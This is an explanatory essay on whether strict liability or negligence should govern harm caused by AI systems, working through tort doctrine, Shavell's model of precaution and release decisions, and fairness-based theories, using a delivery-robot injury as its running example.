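# Strict liability for AI harm: preventing it beforehand or dealing with it afterwards

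## What are strict liability and negligence, and what do "ex ante" and "ex post" mean in arguments about them?

Strict liability is a rule of tort law that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, whether or not they were careless. The main alternative is negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Legal systems use both. In the United States, a driver who hits a pedestrian pays only if the driver was careless, while a firm that blasts rock pays for the damage even if it was careful. Lawyers and economists now disagree about which rule should cover harm from AI systems, and they argue in terms of *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it). This pair of terms is used in at least three senses in this literature, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

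### The elements of a tort

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or their property. The victim (the plaintiff) sues the injurer (the defendant), usually for money. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff in a negligence case must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered a legally recognised injury, and that the breach caused the injury. Motorists, for example, owe pedestrians and other drivers a duty of reasonable care. Courts recognise bodily injury and property damage more readily than purely financial loss.

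Breach depends on what counts as reasonable care. American lawyers often explain this with Judge Learned Hand's formula, from a 1947 case about barges that broke loose from a Manhattan pier with nobody aboard. If a precaution costs B, and omitting it creates a probability P of a loss L, then omitting it is negligent when B < P × L. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a teaching essay, gives the example of a chimney whose sparks have a 1 per cent chance of setting fire to the neighbour's roof and causing $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is $100, so an owner who doesn't fit an $80 spark-catcher is negligent. If the device cost $200, not fitting it would be reasonable.

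Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, describes a streetcar that was speeding when a tree fell on it. At a lower speed it would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding passes the but-for test. But speeding does not make a streetcar more likely to be hit by a falling tree, so the court would not assign liability.

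A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, money to make up for the loss, sometimes including pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, a court may add punitive damages for egregious conduct.

### A careful developer and an injured passer-by

Suppose a company builds an AI system to steer delivery robots through city streets. It runs every test then standard in the industry, pays outsiders to try to break the system, fixes what they find and releases it. A year later the system misreads a temporary ramp, and a robot speeds off the kerb and breaks a passer-by's hip. Her losses come to $200,000. Nobody at the time knew of a test that would have exposed the fault.

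Under negligence, she can show that the company owed her a duty and that the software caused her injury. She can't show breach, because the company did what a reasonable developer would have done, so she bears the $200,000 loss herself. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to show breach, and the company pays. If the company had skipped a standard test that would have caught the fault, she would have won under either rule. The rules differ on residual harm, which is the harm to be expected even after reasonable precautions.

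That residue may be large, because courts define breach narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, which argues for strict liability for frontier AI, law professor Weil points out that when an SUV hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so big a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, checking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not questioning the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood system.

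Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove causation and loss, and her own carelessness may count against her. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, uses "strict liability" to mean a rule under which a negligent victim recovers nothing.

In *Schuck v. Beck* (2021), the Washington Court of Appeals considered both negligence and strict liability claims against one defendant, Tom Reinland. He had bought the contents of a Spokane junkyard, including a sealed tank of chlorine that he said he never saw. A recycler he had hired sold the tank as scrap, and a shearing machine cut it open. The gas killed one worker, and another, Felix Schuck, said it injured him. The court rejected Schuck's ordinary negligence claim but allowed two narrower fault-based claims about supplying dangerous goods. It also held Reinland strictly liable for an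 abnormally dangerous activity. The court acknowledged that the strict liability question was difficult and that the state's supreme court might reverse.

### Where courts apply strict liability

Courts confine strict liability to a few categories, and whether the robot company pays depends on whether it falls into one of them.

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners had a reservoir built on land that covered disused mine workings. The water broke through some old, badly filled shafts and flooded Fletcher's mine. The owners had not known that anything was wrong with the ground, but the Lords still held them liable. They adopted the rule stated by Mr Justice Blackburn in the court below, that a person who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep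 it there "at his peril". Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural use" of land. Lord Cranworth made the owner responsible "however careful he may have been". The engineer and contractor had in fact been careless, but neither lord relied on that. Blackburn allowed an excuse if the escape was the plaintiff's own fault, and perhaps if it was an act of God.

English courts have since read "non-natural" to mean, roughly, unusually risky. Shavell cites a leading 1913 case in which water from a fourth-floor bathroom ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The building's manager was not held strictly liable because an ordinary bathroom poses no great danger.

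American courts developed the idea through the *Restatements of Torts*, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers. Courts often follow them. The second *Restatement* lists factors for judges to weigh, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (2007) reprints: how high the risk is, how likely any harm is to be great, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how far the activity is from common usage, and how badly it suits its location. Judges were also to weigh the activity's danger against its value to the community. The third *Restatement* drops this controversial balancing and keeps two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

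The second condition excludes many activities. Driving is common because a large part of the population does it. An activity carried on by a single firm can also count as common if its effects are felt throughout the community, as with gas pipes and power lines. Shavell lists activities that at least one court has found common, including operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances, spraying pesticides and letting off fireworks (though other courts have called pesticide spraying uncommon). He thinks the condition is a mistake. He argues that if strict liability towards the neighbours is justified when one person carries on a dangerous activity, it is justified for each of a thousand people who do the same. He finds no other country that imposes such a limit, and he traces it to the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement* in 1938, not to earlier case law. His argument seems strong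 if the aim is to prevent accidents, but the condition remains in the *Restatement*, and lawyers dispute whether frontier AI development satisfies the test.

Defective products form another category. A buyer or bystander can recover from a commercial seller by showing that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, without proving carelessness. How strict this is in practice depends on the defect. If one of the delivery robots left the factory with a cracked wheel, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its own blueprint, and the maker's care is no defense. The faulty steering software is in every robot, so a claim about it is a claim about the design, and a court needs a standard for deciding whether the design should have been better.

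Most American courts judge a product's design by whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, trace this test to Hand's formula. The plaintiff has to show that a safer design, at acceptable cost, would have reduced or avoided her injury. Twerski and Henderson drafted the third *Restatement*'s rules on products, and they say they left the word "negligence" out of the main text because many judges were attached to the language of strict liability and they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". As the drafters, they have a stake in calling their test the consensus, and a minority of states still judge designs by what consumers expect. Under the majority test, the passer-by with the broken hip is in the same position as under negligence.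 She probably loses because nobody knew of a safer version of the software, even though her claim is called strict liability.

Vicarious liability is strict for the employer but depends on the employee's fault. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them well. If a technician at the robot company carelessly switched off a speed limiter, the company would be liable for the resulting harm. But under the ordinary doctrine it would not be vicariously liable if everyone involved took care and only the software failed, because no employee would have committed a tort.

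### Three meanings of "ex ante" and "ex post"

Sometimes "ex ante" and "ex post" describe when the law intervenes. Safety rules, licences and inspections are ex ante because an official can enforce them before anybody is hurt. A lawsuit for damages is ex post because it follows the harm. Ben-Shahar explains why some economists prefer regulation for mass accidents: the government may know more than the injurer, the injurer may be unable to pay, some victims never sue, and many separate lawsuits may cost more to run.

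The terms also describe the purpose of liability. Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003) tells law students that the ex post perspective concerns who acted well or badly and whose rights were violated, while the ex ante perspective concerns how a rule will affect future conduct. The entry cautions that this division is too simple, because a theory based on fairness may also take consequences into account.

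The phrases can also describe whose knowledge counts. A court applying the negligence rule must judge the defendant by what a reasonable person could have known before the accident, even though everyone at the trial knows what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people can set that knowledge aside. They played half-hour recordings about a drawbridge to 76 Stanford undergraduates. Some heard a planning hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should pay a bridge operator through the winter. Others heard parallel evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not hiring one. Three quarters of the students at the hearing thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, while a majority of those at the trial found the city negligent. In another version, the judge warned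 about hindsight, but this made no significant difference.

This was a small group of students, and real juries may do better. If they do not, some careful defendants will lose negligence cases, and negligence will work partly like strict liability. Courts have also sometimes used hindsight deliberately. Ben-Shahar, in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, notes that judges assessing a product's design often admit scientific information that was not available when the product was made, and gives asbestos as the prominent example.

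Strict liability is always ex post in timing, because nobody pays until someone is hurt. But a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so the case for strict liability may rest entirely on its ex ante effects. In a letter on a 2024 California bill, quoted by Weil, the AI developer Anthropic favoured measures that apply after harm but aim to prevent it. It wanted the state to concentrate "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under pure strict liability, what the developer could have foreseen is mostly irrelevant, because there is no breach to prove. Foreseeability matters again where a statute adds a development-risk defence, which excuses a danger that nobody could have discovered at the time.

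### The two justifications

The ex ante justification for strict liability is that a developer who must pay for all the harm it causes will count that harm as a cost of doing business, and so has a reason to take precautions that a court would not have thought to demand. Shavell's example is a builder who replaces an ageing crane even though a plaintiff could not easily have proved that the old one needed replacing. The developer also has a reason to ask whether to carry on the activity at all, and on what scale, which courts do not consider when they judge the SUV driver. Economists have formalized this reasoning in a model of precaution and activity levels.

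The ex post justification for strict liability starts from a loss that has already happened and that someone must bear. A business can usually absorb or insure against the loss more easily than an injured individual can, and it can spread the cost over all its customers by raising its prices slightly. Blackburn also thought it just that the person who brought the water there should answer for it, since no harm could have occurred if he had not brought it. But on some theories of corrective justice, one person owes another compensation only for acting wrongly, and the careful developer has not acted wrongly. The prospect of paying also gives the injurer an incentive to limit the damage after an accident has begun.

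A legislator who accepts strict liability in order to compensate victims will write a different statute from one who accepts it in order to deter harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident and makes it easier for victims to collect. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if the aim is compensation, since a company has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond the limit. Compulsory insurance helps compensation by ensuring that there is money to pay victims, but its value for deterrence depends more on whether the premium rises with the danger. Punitive damages exceed the victim's loss by definition, so the aim of compensation cannot justify them, but Weil wants courts to award them after small AI accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. A development-risk defence denies compensation to the woman with the broken hip, although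 her injury is just as bad as if the company had known of the fault. It is harder to say whether the defence also weakens prevention. The threat of liability cannot make a company guard against a danger it does not see, but, as Ben-Shahar explains, it can give the company a reason to look for dangers.

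## How does having to pay for harm change precaution beforehand?

A developer that expects to pay for accidents must decide beforehand how much to spend on safety and whether to go ahead at all. Under ideal conditions, strict liability and negligence lead it to spend the same amount on safety. But under negligence, it will sometimes go ahead with a project whose dangers to other people outweigh its value.

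This way of thinking about accidents is fairly recent. According to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, people used to see only one economic question about accidents, how best to compensate victims. That changed after Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase began publishing on the subject around 1960.

### How much to spend on safety

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system. The release is worth $5m to the developer, before any spending on safety, but it could cause an accident that costs other people $100m. Without safety spending, the risk of the accident is 10%. A $2m testing programme would cut the risk to 4%, and a more thorough $5m programme would cut it to 2%.

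With no testing, the expected harm is 10% of $100m, or $10m. With the $2m programme, the expected harm is $4m, and the total cost to society is $6m. With the $5m programme, the expected harm is only $2m, but the total is $7m. The $2m programme is therefore best, because the $5m programme costs $3m more and prevents only another $2m of expected harm.

In the general model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), x is the amount the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do. More care lowers p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best amount of spending for society, s, minimizes x + p(x)h. If the injurer can vary its spending smoothly, s is the point where −p′(s)h = 1, which means the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

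Under strict liability, the developer pays x for care and pays h whenever there is an accident, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so the developer spends s.

Under negligence, suppose courts require developers to spend s, the amount that minimises x + p(x)h. A developer that spends at least s owes no damages, so it has no reason to spend more than s. A developer that spends some smaller amount x is negligent and must pay for any accident, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. That is at least s + p(s)h, which is more than s. The developer's cheapest option is again to spend s.

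In the example, if courts require the $2m programme, the costs are:

| Spending on safety | Risk | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m | $6m | $2m |
| $5m | 2% | $2m | $7m | $7m | $5m |

The $2m programme is the developer's cheapest choice under both strict liability and negligence. Shavell credits Brown with the first proof of this, in 1973. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, it also has to find out what the developer did and work out what other precautions would have cost and achieved.

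Under Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the loss. The formula also selects the $2m programme, but only if P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of the loss. Shavell was using that definition by 2018, but *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) defines P as the probability of the loss without the precaution. A developer that has paid for the $2m programme might be able to upgrade to the $5m one for another $3m. Without the upgrade, the risk is 4%, so on the 2002 definition P × L is $4m and the developer is negligent if it doesn't upgrade. But the upgrade reduces the risk by only two percentage points, so on the 2018 definition, which is the one that minimises total cost, P × L is $2m and the developer is not negligent.

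The definitions agree when a precaution removes the risk entirely, so the difference is easy to miss. The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which Hand considered a barge whose charter included an attendant, apparently only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. At any given hour, somebody either was or was not aboard. Software testing, however, comes in degrees, so a court would have to compare each level with the next. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now use. Few judges do the arithmetic. Shavell claims only that courts behave roughly as if they were minimising total cost, because they weigh risks against burdens, usually from a sense of fairness.

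### Whether to release at all

Under negligence, the developer spends $2m on testing, owes nothing if there is an accident, and makes a $3m profit, so it releases the system. But the release is worth $5m and costs society $6m in testing and expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer faces the full $6m and expects to lose $1m, so it does not release the system. With no liability, it would release the system untested, and the expected loss to society would be $5m.

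Shavell set out this activity-level result in his 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to take the right care if it goes ahead, but only strict liability gives it the right incentive not to go ahead.

Under negligence, the developer can ignore the $4m of residual harm because it falls on the victims. Strict liability makes the developer count that harm as well. It does not make developers internalise the cost of their precautions, as people sometimes say, because the developer pays for its own testing under every rule. Nor does strict liability push developers towards the safest option available. A strictly liable developer would still turn down the $5m programme, because it would rather pay another $2m in expected damages than another $3m for testing.

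The choice of rule matters only for releases worth between $2m and $6m. A release worth more than that goes ahead under both rules, and one worth less goes ahead under neither. The $4m gap between the two figures is the residual harm. If the $2m programme cut the risk to 0.1%, the residual harm would be $100,000, and the gap would shrink to that amount. This is why economists think strict liability is most useful for activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful.

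The activity level also includes how much of something people do. Shavell gives figures for a repeatable activity, such as walking a dog that might bite. Each walk costs 3 in care and leaves 10 in expected harm. The first walk is worth 40 to the owner, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. A strictly liable owner stops after two walks, because a third would bring 9 and cost 13. Under negligence, the owner counts only the 3 for care and takes a third walk. With no liability, the owner takes no care and goes out four times. In general, if b(z) is the benefit of doing something z times, a strictly liable person continues until the benefit of one more time, b′(z), falls to the cost of care plus the expected harm, s + p(s)h, while a person under negligence continues until it falls to s.

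For a company, the effect usually works through prices. Shavell's example in the 1980 article is taxis. Under negligence, careful drivers have no liability costs, competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the cabs, and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, and people take fewer rides, even if they never think about pedestrians.

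The argument is weaker if the victims are the company's own customers and they understand the risk. Diners who know the chance of food poisoning will consider it when deciding whether to eat out, so negligence works as well as strict liability. But if they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often under negligence. Strict liability fixes this by adding the cost of the harm to the bill, at least for harms that money can compensate. Subscribers to an AI service might be like diners, but a passer-by injured by its software hasn't bought the service or agreed to the risk.

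Courts applying negligence could partly offset this by demanding more care than s. In the 1980 article, Shavell shows that the best standard under negligence is generally above s, because the extra expense discourages the activity. If courts required the $5m programme in the example, the developer would comply, since $5m is less than the $6m it would expect to pay if it stopped at the $2m programme. It would then gain nothing from a release worth $5m. But developers with more valuable releases would also have to spend an extra $3m to prevent $2m of harm.

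### Precautions that courts cannot see

Real courts, unlike the one in the example, don't know about every precaution a developer could take, which gives a separate argument for strict liability. Suppose the developer could cut the risk from 4% to 3% by spending another $500,000 so that its engineers have time to read the test logs closely. This is worth doing because it would prevent $1m of expected harm. But a court can hardly find out afterwards how closely somebody read a log, so it can't make close reading part of the legal standard, and under negligence the developer keeps the $500,000. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know about the precaution. If the developer goes ahead with the release, it spends the money because it expects to save $1m in damages.

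Shavell gives similar examples, such as how often a driver checks the mirrors or whether a blasting firm could have used a new test the court has never heard of. He finds an early version of the point in Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1881 discussion of *Rylands v Fletcher*. Holmes reasoned that a trial can only look into so much, and that the safest course may therefore be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

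Mistakes by courts can also lead to too much care. A developer that worries a court will underrate its efforts may spend more than s to protect itself. Under negligence, a developer might therefore spend too much on tests that leave written records and too little on other precautions.

The distinction between care and activity level can also be unclear. In *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, Dari Mattiacci imagines a man who can cycle home by a long, safe path or a short, dangerous road. Taking the road could count as doing too much of a risky activity or as taking too little care, and Dari Mattiacci argues that the usual definitions can't settle which. He would define care as whatever courts examine when deciding whether someone was negligent, and activity level as whatever they leave out.

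This seems right, so the activity-level result depends on what courts are able and willing to examine. If a court knew all the numbers in the example, it could hold that releasing the system was itself negligent, because the release cost $6m and was worth $5m. A negligence rule would then prevent the release too.

Courts do sometimes judge whether an activity was worth the risk. Dari Mattiacci cites an 1871 case about a man who went onto a railway line to save a child and died when a train hit him. The jury did not consider him careless. A later commentator thought the result would have been different if he had gone after a kitten. Dari Mattiacci also cites Gilles, who found in 1992 that American negligence law controls activity levels more than scholars had recognised. Still, the third *Restatement* describes negligence claims about a person's whole activity as uncommon. According to Shavell,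 this is because a court would need to know how much the activity is worth to the person doing it, which is hard to find out.

### Common activities

The model supports Shavell's objection to limiting strict liability to uncommon activities. A developer decides whether to test its system and whether to release it based on its own costs and the damages it expects to pay, not on how many other developers do the same. If a hundred developers faced the decision in the example, each with its own potential victims, all of them would release under negligence, and society would lose $100m instead of $1m.

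American law withholds strict liability from common activities, where it could prevent the most harm. Shavell says that even the opposite rule, with strict liability only for common activities, would be an improvement. He compares the few people who keep poisonous snakes with the many who drive. In 2015, motor vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States. Strictly liable drivers might avoid roads full of cyclists and look at their phones less, even though courts often can't detect phone use.

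Landes and Posner defend the limit by arguing that common activities are usually valuable enough that people would continue them under either rule. Shavell replies that a common activity may have a high total value because millions of people do it, but it need not be worth more to each of them than an uncommon one. Most people also choose how much of an activity to do, and may cut back on the least valuable part. He accepts that Landes and Posner's argument has some force for all-or-nothing decisions. For example, a release worth $50m would go ahead under both rules, though strict liability would still give the developer a reason to read its test logs closely.

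George Fletcher, a legal theorist, argued on moral grounds that people who impose similar risks on one another should not be strictly liable to each other. Shavell answers with the example of farmers who burn off their fields and sometimes set fire to their neighbours' land. Suppose each farmer loses $500 a year to these fires, and a precaution costing each farmer $100 a year would prevent them, but courts can't observe whether anyone takes it. None of the farmers would take the precaution under negligence, but all would under strict liability, leaving each of them $400 a year better off.

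Others worry that strict liability would raise the cost of litigation, since victims can bring more claims if they don't have to prove fault. Shavell thinks the total cost could rise or fall, because there would also be fewer accidents, and cases would be simpler and easier to settle.

In his argument about numbers, he assumes that each injurer's effect on its victims is separate from everyone else's. He leaves out collisions between cars, where both drivers often suffer harm. Accidents that several companies' AI systems cause together would raise a similar difficulty.

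### When other people can prevent the harm

Calabresi asked who could have avoided the harm from an accident at the lowest cost. Lawyers now call that party the cheapest cost avoider. In Shavell's example, an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and a victim can prevent it by spending 20. It would be wasteful for both to act, so the injurer should, and will if the law makes the injurer pay for the loss.

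Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, made this the basis of a legal test that they preferred to Hand's. A court using their test decides who was in the best position to weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. It doesn't have to decide which precautions were worth taking. A passer-by injured by software they had never heard of was surely not in that position. It may be harder to choose between the software's developer and a hospital that has adapted it for its own wards.

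Shavell warns that the idea of a single cheapest avoider can mislead, because in most accidents both sides should take precautions. In his example, the total cost is 15 if nobody takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does and 11 if both do. If strictly liable injurers must compensate every victim in full, victims have no financial reason to be careful, and the total is 13. If careless victims recover nothing, victims take care and the total falls to 11. A negligence rule also brings it down to 11, because victims bear the losses that careful injurers cause.

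Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on care and harm can make both sides choose the right activity level. For example, drivers drive too much under negligence, while pedestrians walk too much under strict liability because they can expect compensation as long as they are careful. For both to choose correctly, each would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other cannot achieve that.

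The choice between the rules then depends on whose behaviour matters more. Shavell thinks the injurer's usually does. Injurers tend to have more precautions available, and courts find those precautions harder to judge, while potential victims already have a good reason to avoid serious injury. He calls these "empirical intuitions" and concedes that the point about victims doesn't apply to property damage. If an AI system mainly endangered other companies' computer networks, those companies' precautions, such as keeping backups, would depend more on whether they expected compensation.

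### What the model assumes

The case for strict liability in the example depends on several assumptions:

- The developer can pay the full $100m. If it could pay only part, it would count only part of the residual harm.
- Damages equal the harm. If courts awarded $50m for a $100m accident, the developer's expected cost with the $2m programme would be $4m, and it would release.
- Victims can prove causation. If they had only a 50% chance of tracing the accident to the developer, the effect would be the same as halving the damages.
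- There are no externalised benefits. If the release gave other people $2m of benefits for which nobody paid the developer, society would gain $1m from it, but a strictly liable developer would still not release (Shavell's remedy is a subsidy).
- The developer knows the risk, and treats a 4% chance of losing $100m as a cost of $4m. If it wrongly believed that the $2m programme cut the risk to 1%, it would put the cost of the release at $3m and go ahead under either rule.

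In the model, injurers' incentives don't depend on whether the victims receive the money. In a footnote, Shavell describes a scheme in which injurers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses. This would lead both sides to choose the right care and the right activity level, which no liability rule can do. The developer in the example has the same reason not to release whether it would owe the $100m to its victims or to the state. On the incentive argument, the only reason to compensate victims is that expecting compensation gives them a reason to bring a case, which helps to enforce the rule.

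## Why make a careful party pay once harm has happened?

Other arguments for strict liability focus on the victim's loss, such as the $200,000 a woman lost when the delivery robot broke her hip. To separate these arguments from deterrence, suppose that liability would change nobody's behaviour, so the robot company would have run the same tests and sent out the same robots with or without it. Some of the arguments are still reasons to make the company pay, but others show only that the woman shouldn't have to bear the whole loss herself.

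### Spreading the loss

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth one exploded and cut her hand deeply. Although she couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong, a majority of the California Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for her in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). The jury could infer negligence, despite the bottler's evidence of its pressure checks and inspections, because bottles don't ordinarily explode if the bottler has taken care and nobody has mishandled them since.

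Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to stop relying on negligence in such cases. He thought a manufacturer should be liable whenever a defect in its product injures someone, if it sold the product knowing that people would use it without inspection. He wrote that an injury can be "an overwhelming misfortune to the person injured, and a needless one", because the manufacturer can insure against it and pass the cost on to the public.

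Traynor also wanted to place responsibility wherever it would best reduce the danger, which is an argument from deterrence. He added that an injured person who doesn't know how a factory works can hardly answer the maker's evidence that it was careful. That is a good reason to worry about negligence that victims can't prove, but when everyone agrees the company was careful, the case for making it pay has to rest on the argument about insurance.

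Calabresi examined the idea more closely in his 1961 article *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*. According to Geistfeld (2014), he found that "risk distribution" could mean how liability affects the use of scarce resources, how it spreads losses across society, or how far it produces a morally desirable distribution. Calabresi later counted the burden that accidents leave behind separately from the accidents themselves and from the expense of running the legal system. A society can reduce this burden even if it can't reduce the number of accidents.

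In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) rejects loss spreading as a basis for tort law but explains the economics behind it. The economic argument assumes that each further dollar of loss hurts a person more than the one before, an assumption also used to defend progressive income tax. Suppose the passer-by had $250,000 and the injury costs her $200,000 of it. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, she loses ln(250,000/50,000), or about 1.6 units of well-being. If the company pays and recovers the money from 100,000 customers, each as rich as she was, every customer pays $2. Together they still pay $200,000, but they lose about 0.8 units of well-being, half of what she would have lost.

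Loss spreading is a reason to compensate her even if doing so prevents no accidents. But it isn't a reason to make the robot company pay, because 100,000 taxpayers or 100,000 customers of her own insurer could pay $2 each just as easily. If a student cycling carefully had injured a wealthy executive, loss spreading would even be a reason to leave the loss with the executive. Fletcher objects to loss spreading on these grounds. He thinks liability should depend on what defendants have done, not on who they are, and that redistribution is a job for taxation.

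### Who imposed the risk

Fletcher's own theory is that victims have a right to compensation if the injurer exposed them to a risk greater in degree than, and different in order from, any they imposed in return. An aircraft endangers the people living beneath it, but they don't endanger it, so its owner should pay for damage on the ground even if the pilot flew well. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other anything unless somebody was careless.

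Fletcher finds the same idea in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910). A ship's captain kept his vessel tied to a dock during a two-day storm, when putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and did $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the captain had acted reasonably, but still made the shipping company pay. Fletcher argues that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from harm, and that compensation makes up for losing it. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the activity is useful or how the judgment affects anyone's future conduct.

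The passer-by imposed no comparable risk on the robot company, so she has a right to compensation. But Fletcher separates her right from the company's duty to pay, because an injurer may have an excuse. In one of his examples, a Utah irrigation company's blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court rejected the farmer's claim because the company could not have anticipated this. Fletcher regards that as an excuse of unavoidable ignorance, and thinks it can apply even under strict liability.

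The robot company could say that it, too, was unavoidably ignorant, since no known test would have exposed the fault. Fletcher expects this excuse to be rare in strict liability cases, because people who carry on dangerous activities usually know their characteristic risks. Knocking somebody over seems to be a characteristic risk of sending robots along pavements, even if the company didn't know about this fault, so the victim would probably win. That argument would be harder to make if an AI system caused a kind of harm nobody had imagined. On Fletcher's account, a victim whose injurer had an excuse would keep her right to compensation, but might have to get the money from social insurance. He also says that if damages would have an undesirable economic effect on the defendant, the just response would be a subsidy or a public compensation scheme.

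It isn't always clear which risks cancel out. Fletcher admits that he can't easily say whether a car and a bicycle impose the same kind of risk, or how many people must take up crop dusting before the risk becomes reciprocal. If half the households in a city sent robots out on errands, his theory might give the passer-by a weaker claim, even though her injury would be the same. Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He thinks two other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefited from the activity. Both still favour the passer-by, who could hardly have avoided the robot and gained nothing from its delivery.

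### Who caused the harm and who profits

Richard Epstein's *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) instead bases liability on causation. He argued that people who cause harm should ordinarily pay for it, even if the risk they took was reasonable. The simplest case is one person hitting another. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) explains that product defects come under what Epstein called "dangerous conditions". On his view, the company itself owes the woman money because its robot knocked her over, regardless of the company's wealth or insurance, or the award's effect on future behaviour.

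Many legal theorists doubt that causation can determine who should pay. On a but-for test, the passer-by also caused the accident, because it would not have happened if she had stayed at home. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein answers a 1988 critique by Stephen Perry and maintains that a rigorous idea of causation can support strict liability. Ordinary usage supports him here, since anyone watching would say that the robot hit the woman, not that she hit the robot. Ordinary usage is less helpful when a hospital adapts a developer's model, a doctor follows the model's bad advice and the patient is harmed, because the developer, the hospital and the doctor all contributed but none of them struck the patient.

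Keating argues that a business and its customers should bear the cost of the accidents that are characteristic of a risky activity, because they enjoy its benefits. He claims that even a careful company acts unreasonably if it keeps the benefits and leaves whoever happens to be injured to bear the cost, not that it acts wrongly by taking the risk.

He develops this from *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to a ship under repair in Brooklyn, turned wheels that flooded the drydock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and parts of the dock sank. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable to the dock's owner, although he doubted that this would prevent accidents. The owner could fit locks to its valves, and better screening of sailors seemed unlikely to help. He also didn't think a defendant should be liable just because it was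 better able to pay. He relied on a sense of justice that an enterprise can't disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. The government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he'd been drinking.

Friendly's judgment comes about as close as a real case does to assuming that liability changes nobody's behaviour, and he still made the government pay. Other judges also appeal to fairness. Keating cites James Henderson's study of product liability decisions, about 15 per cent of which gave explicit policy reasons. In those decisions, judges developed fairness arguments 18 per cent more often than efficiency arguments. Henderson also found that judges who relied on fairness found it harder to explain why it supported their conclusion.

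Fletcher would call Keating's argument loss spreading under another name. Keating replies that his argument depends on the enterprise having created the risk and profited from it. But it also depends on spreading, because he defends strict liability where a firm can distribute the cost among those who benefit. A robot company with 100,000 customers can do that far more easily than a researcher who gives a model away. The argument also seems to allow a levy on the whole robot industry, since the beneficiaries would still pay. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, Keating (2000) says that tort theorists should care more about fairly dividing an activity's burdens and benefits, which he describes as distributive justice.

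### Cheaper ways to compensate

A lawsuit is an expensive way to get money to an injured person. Suppose it takes $100,000 in lawyers' fees, experts' fees and court costs to move $200,000 from the robot company to the passer-by, while her own insurer could have paid her the same amount with $20,000 of administration. If liability prevents no accidents, the extra $80,000 buys neither safety nor more compensation. And if she is insured, her insurer has already spread the loss among its customers, so the lawsuit only shifts it to the robot company's customers.

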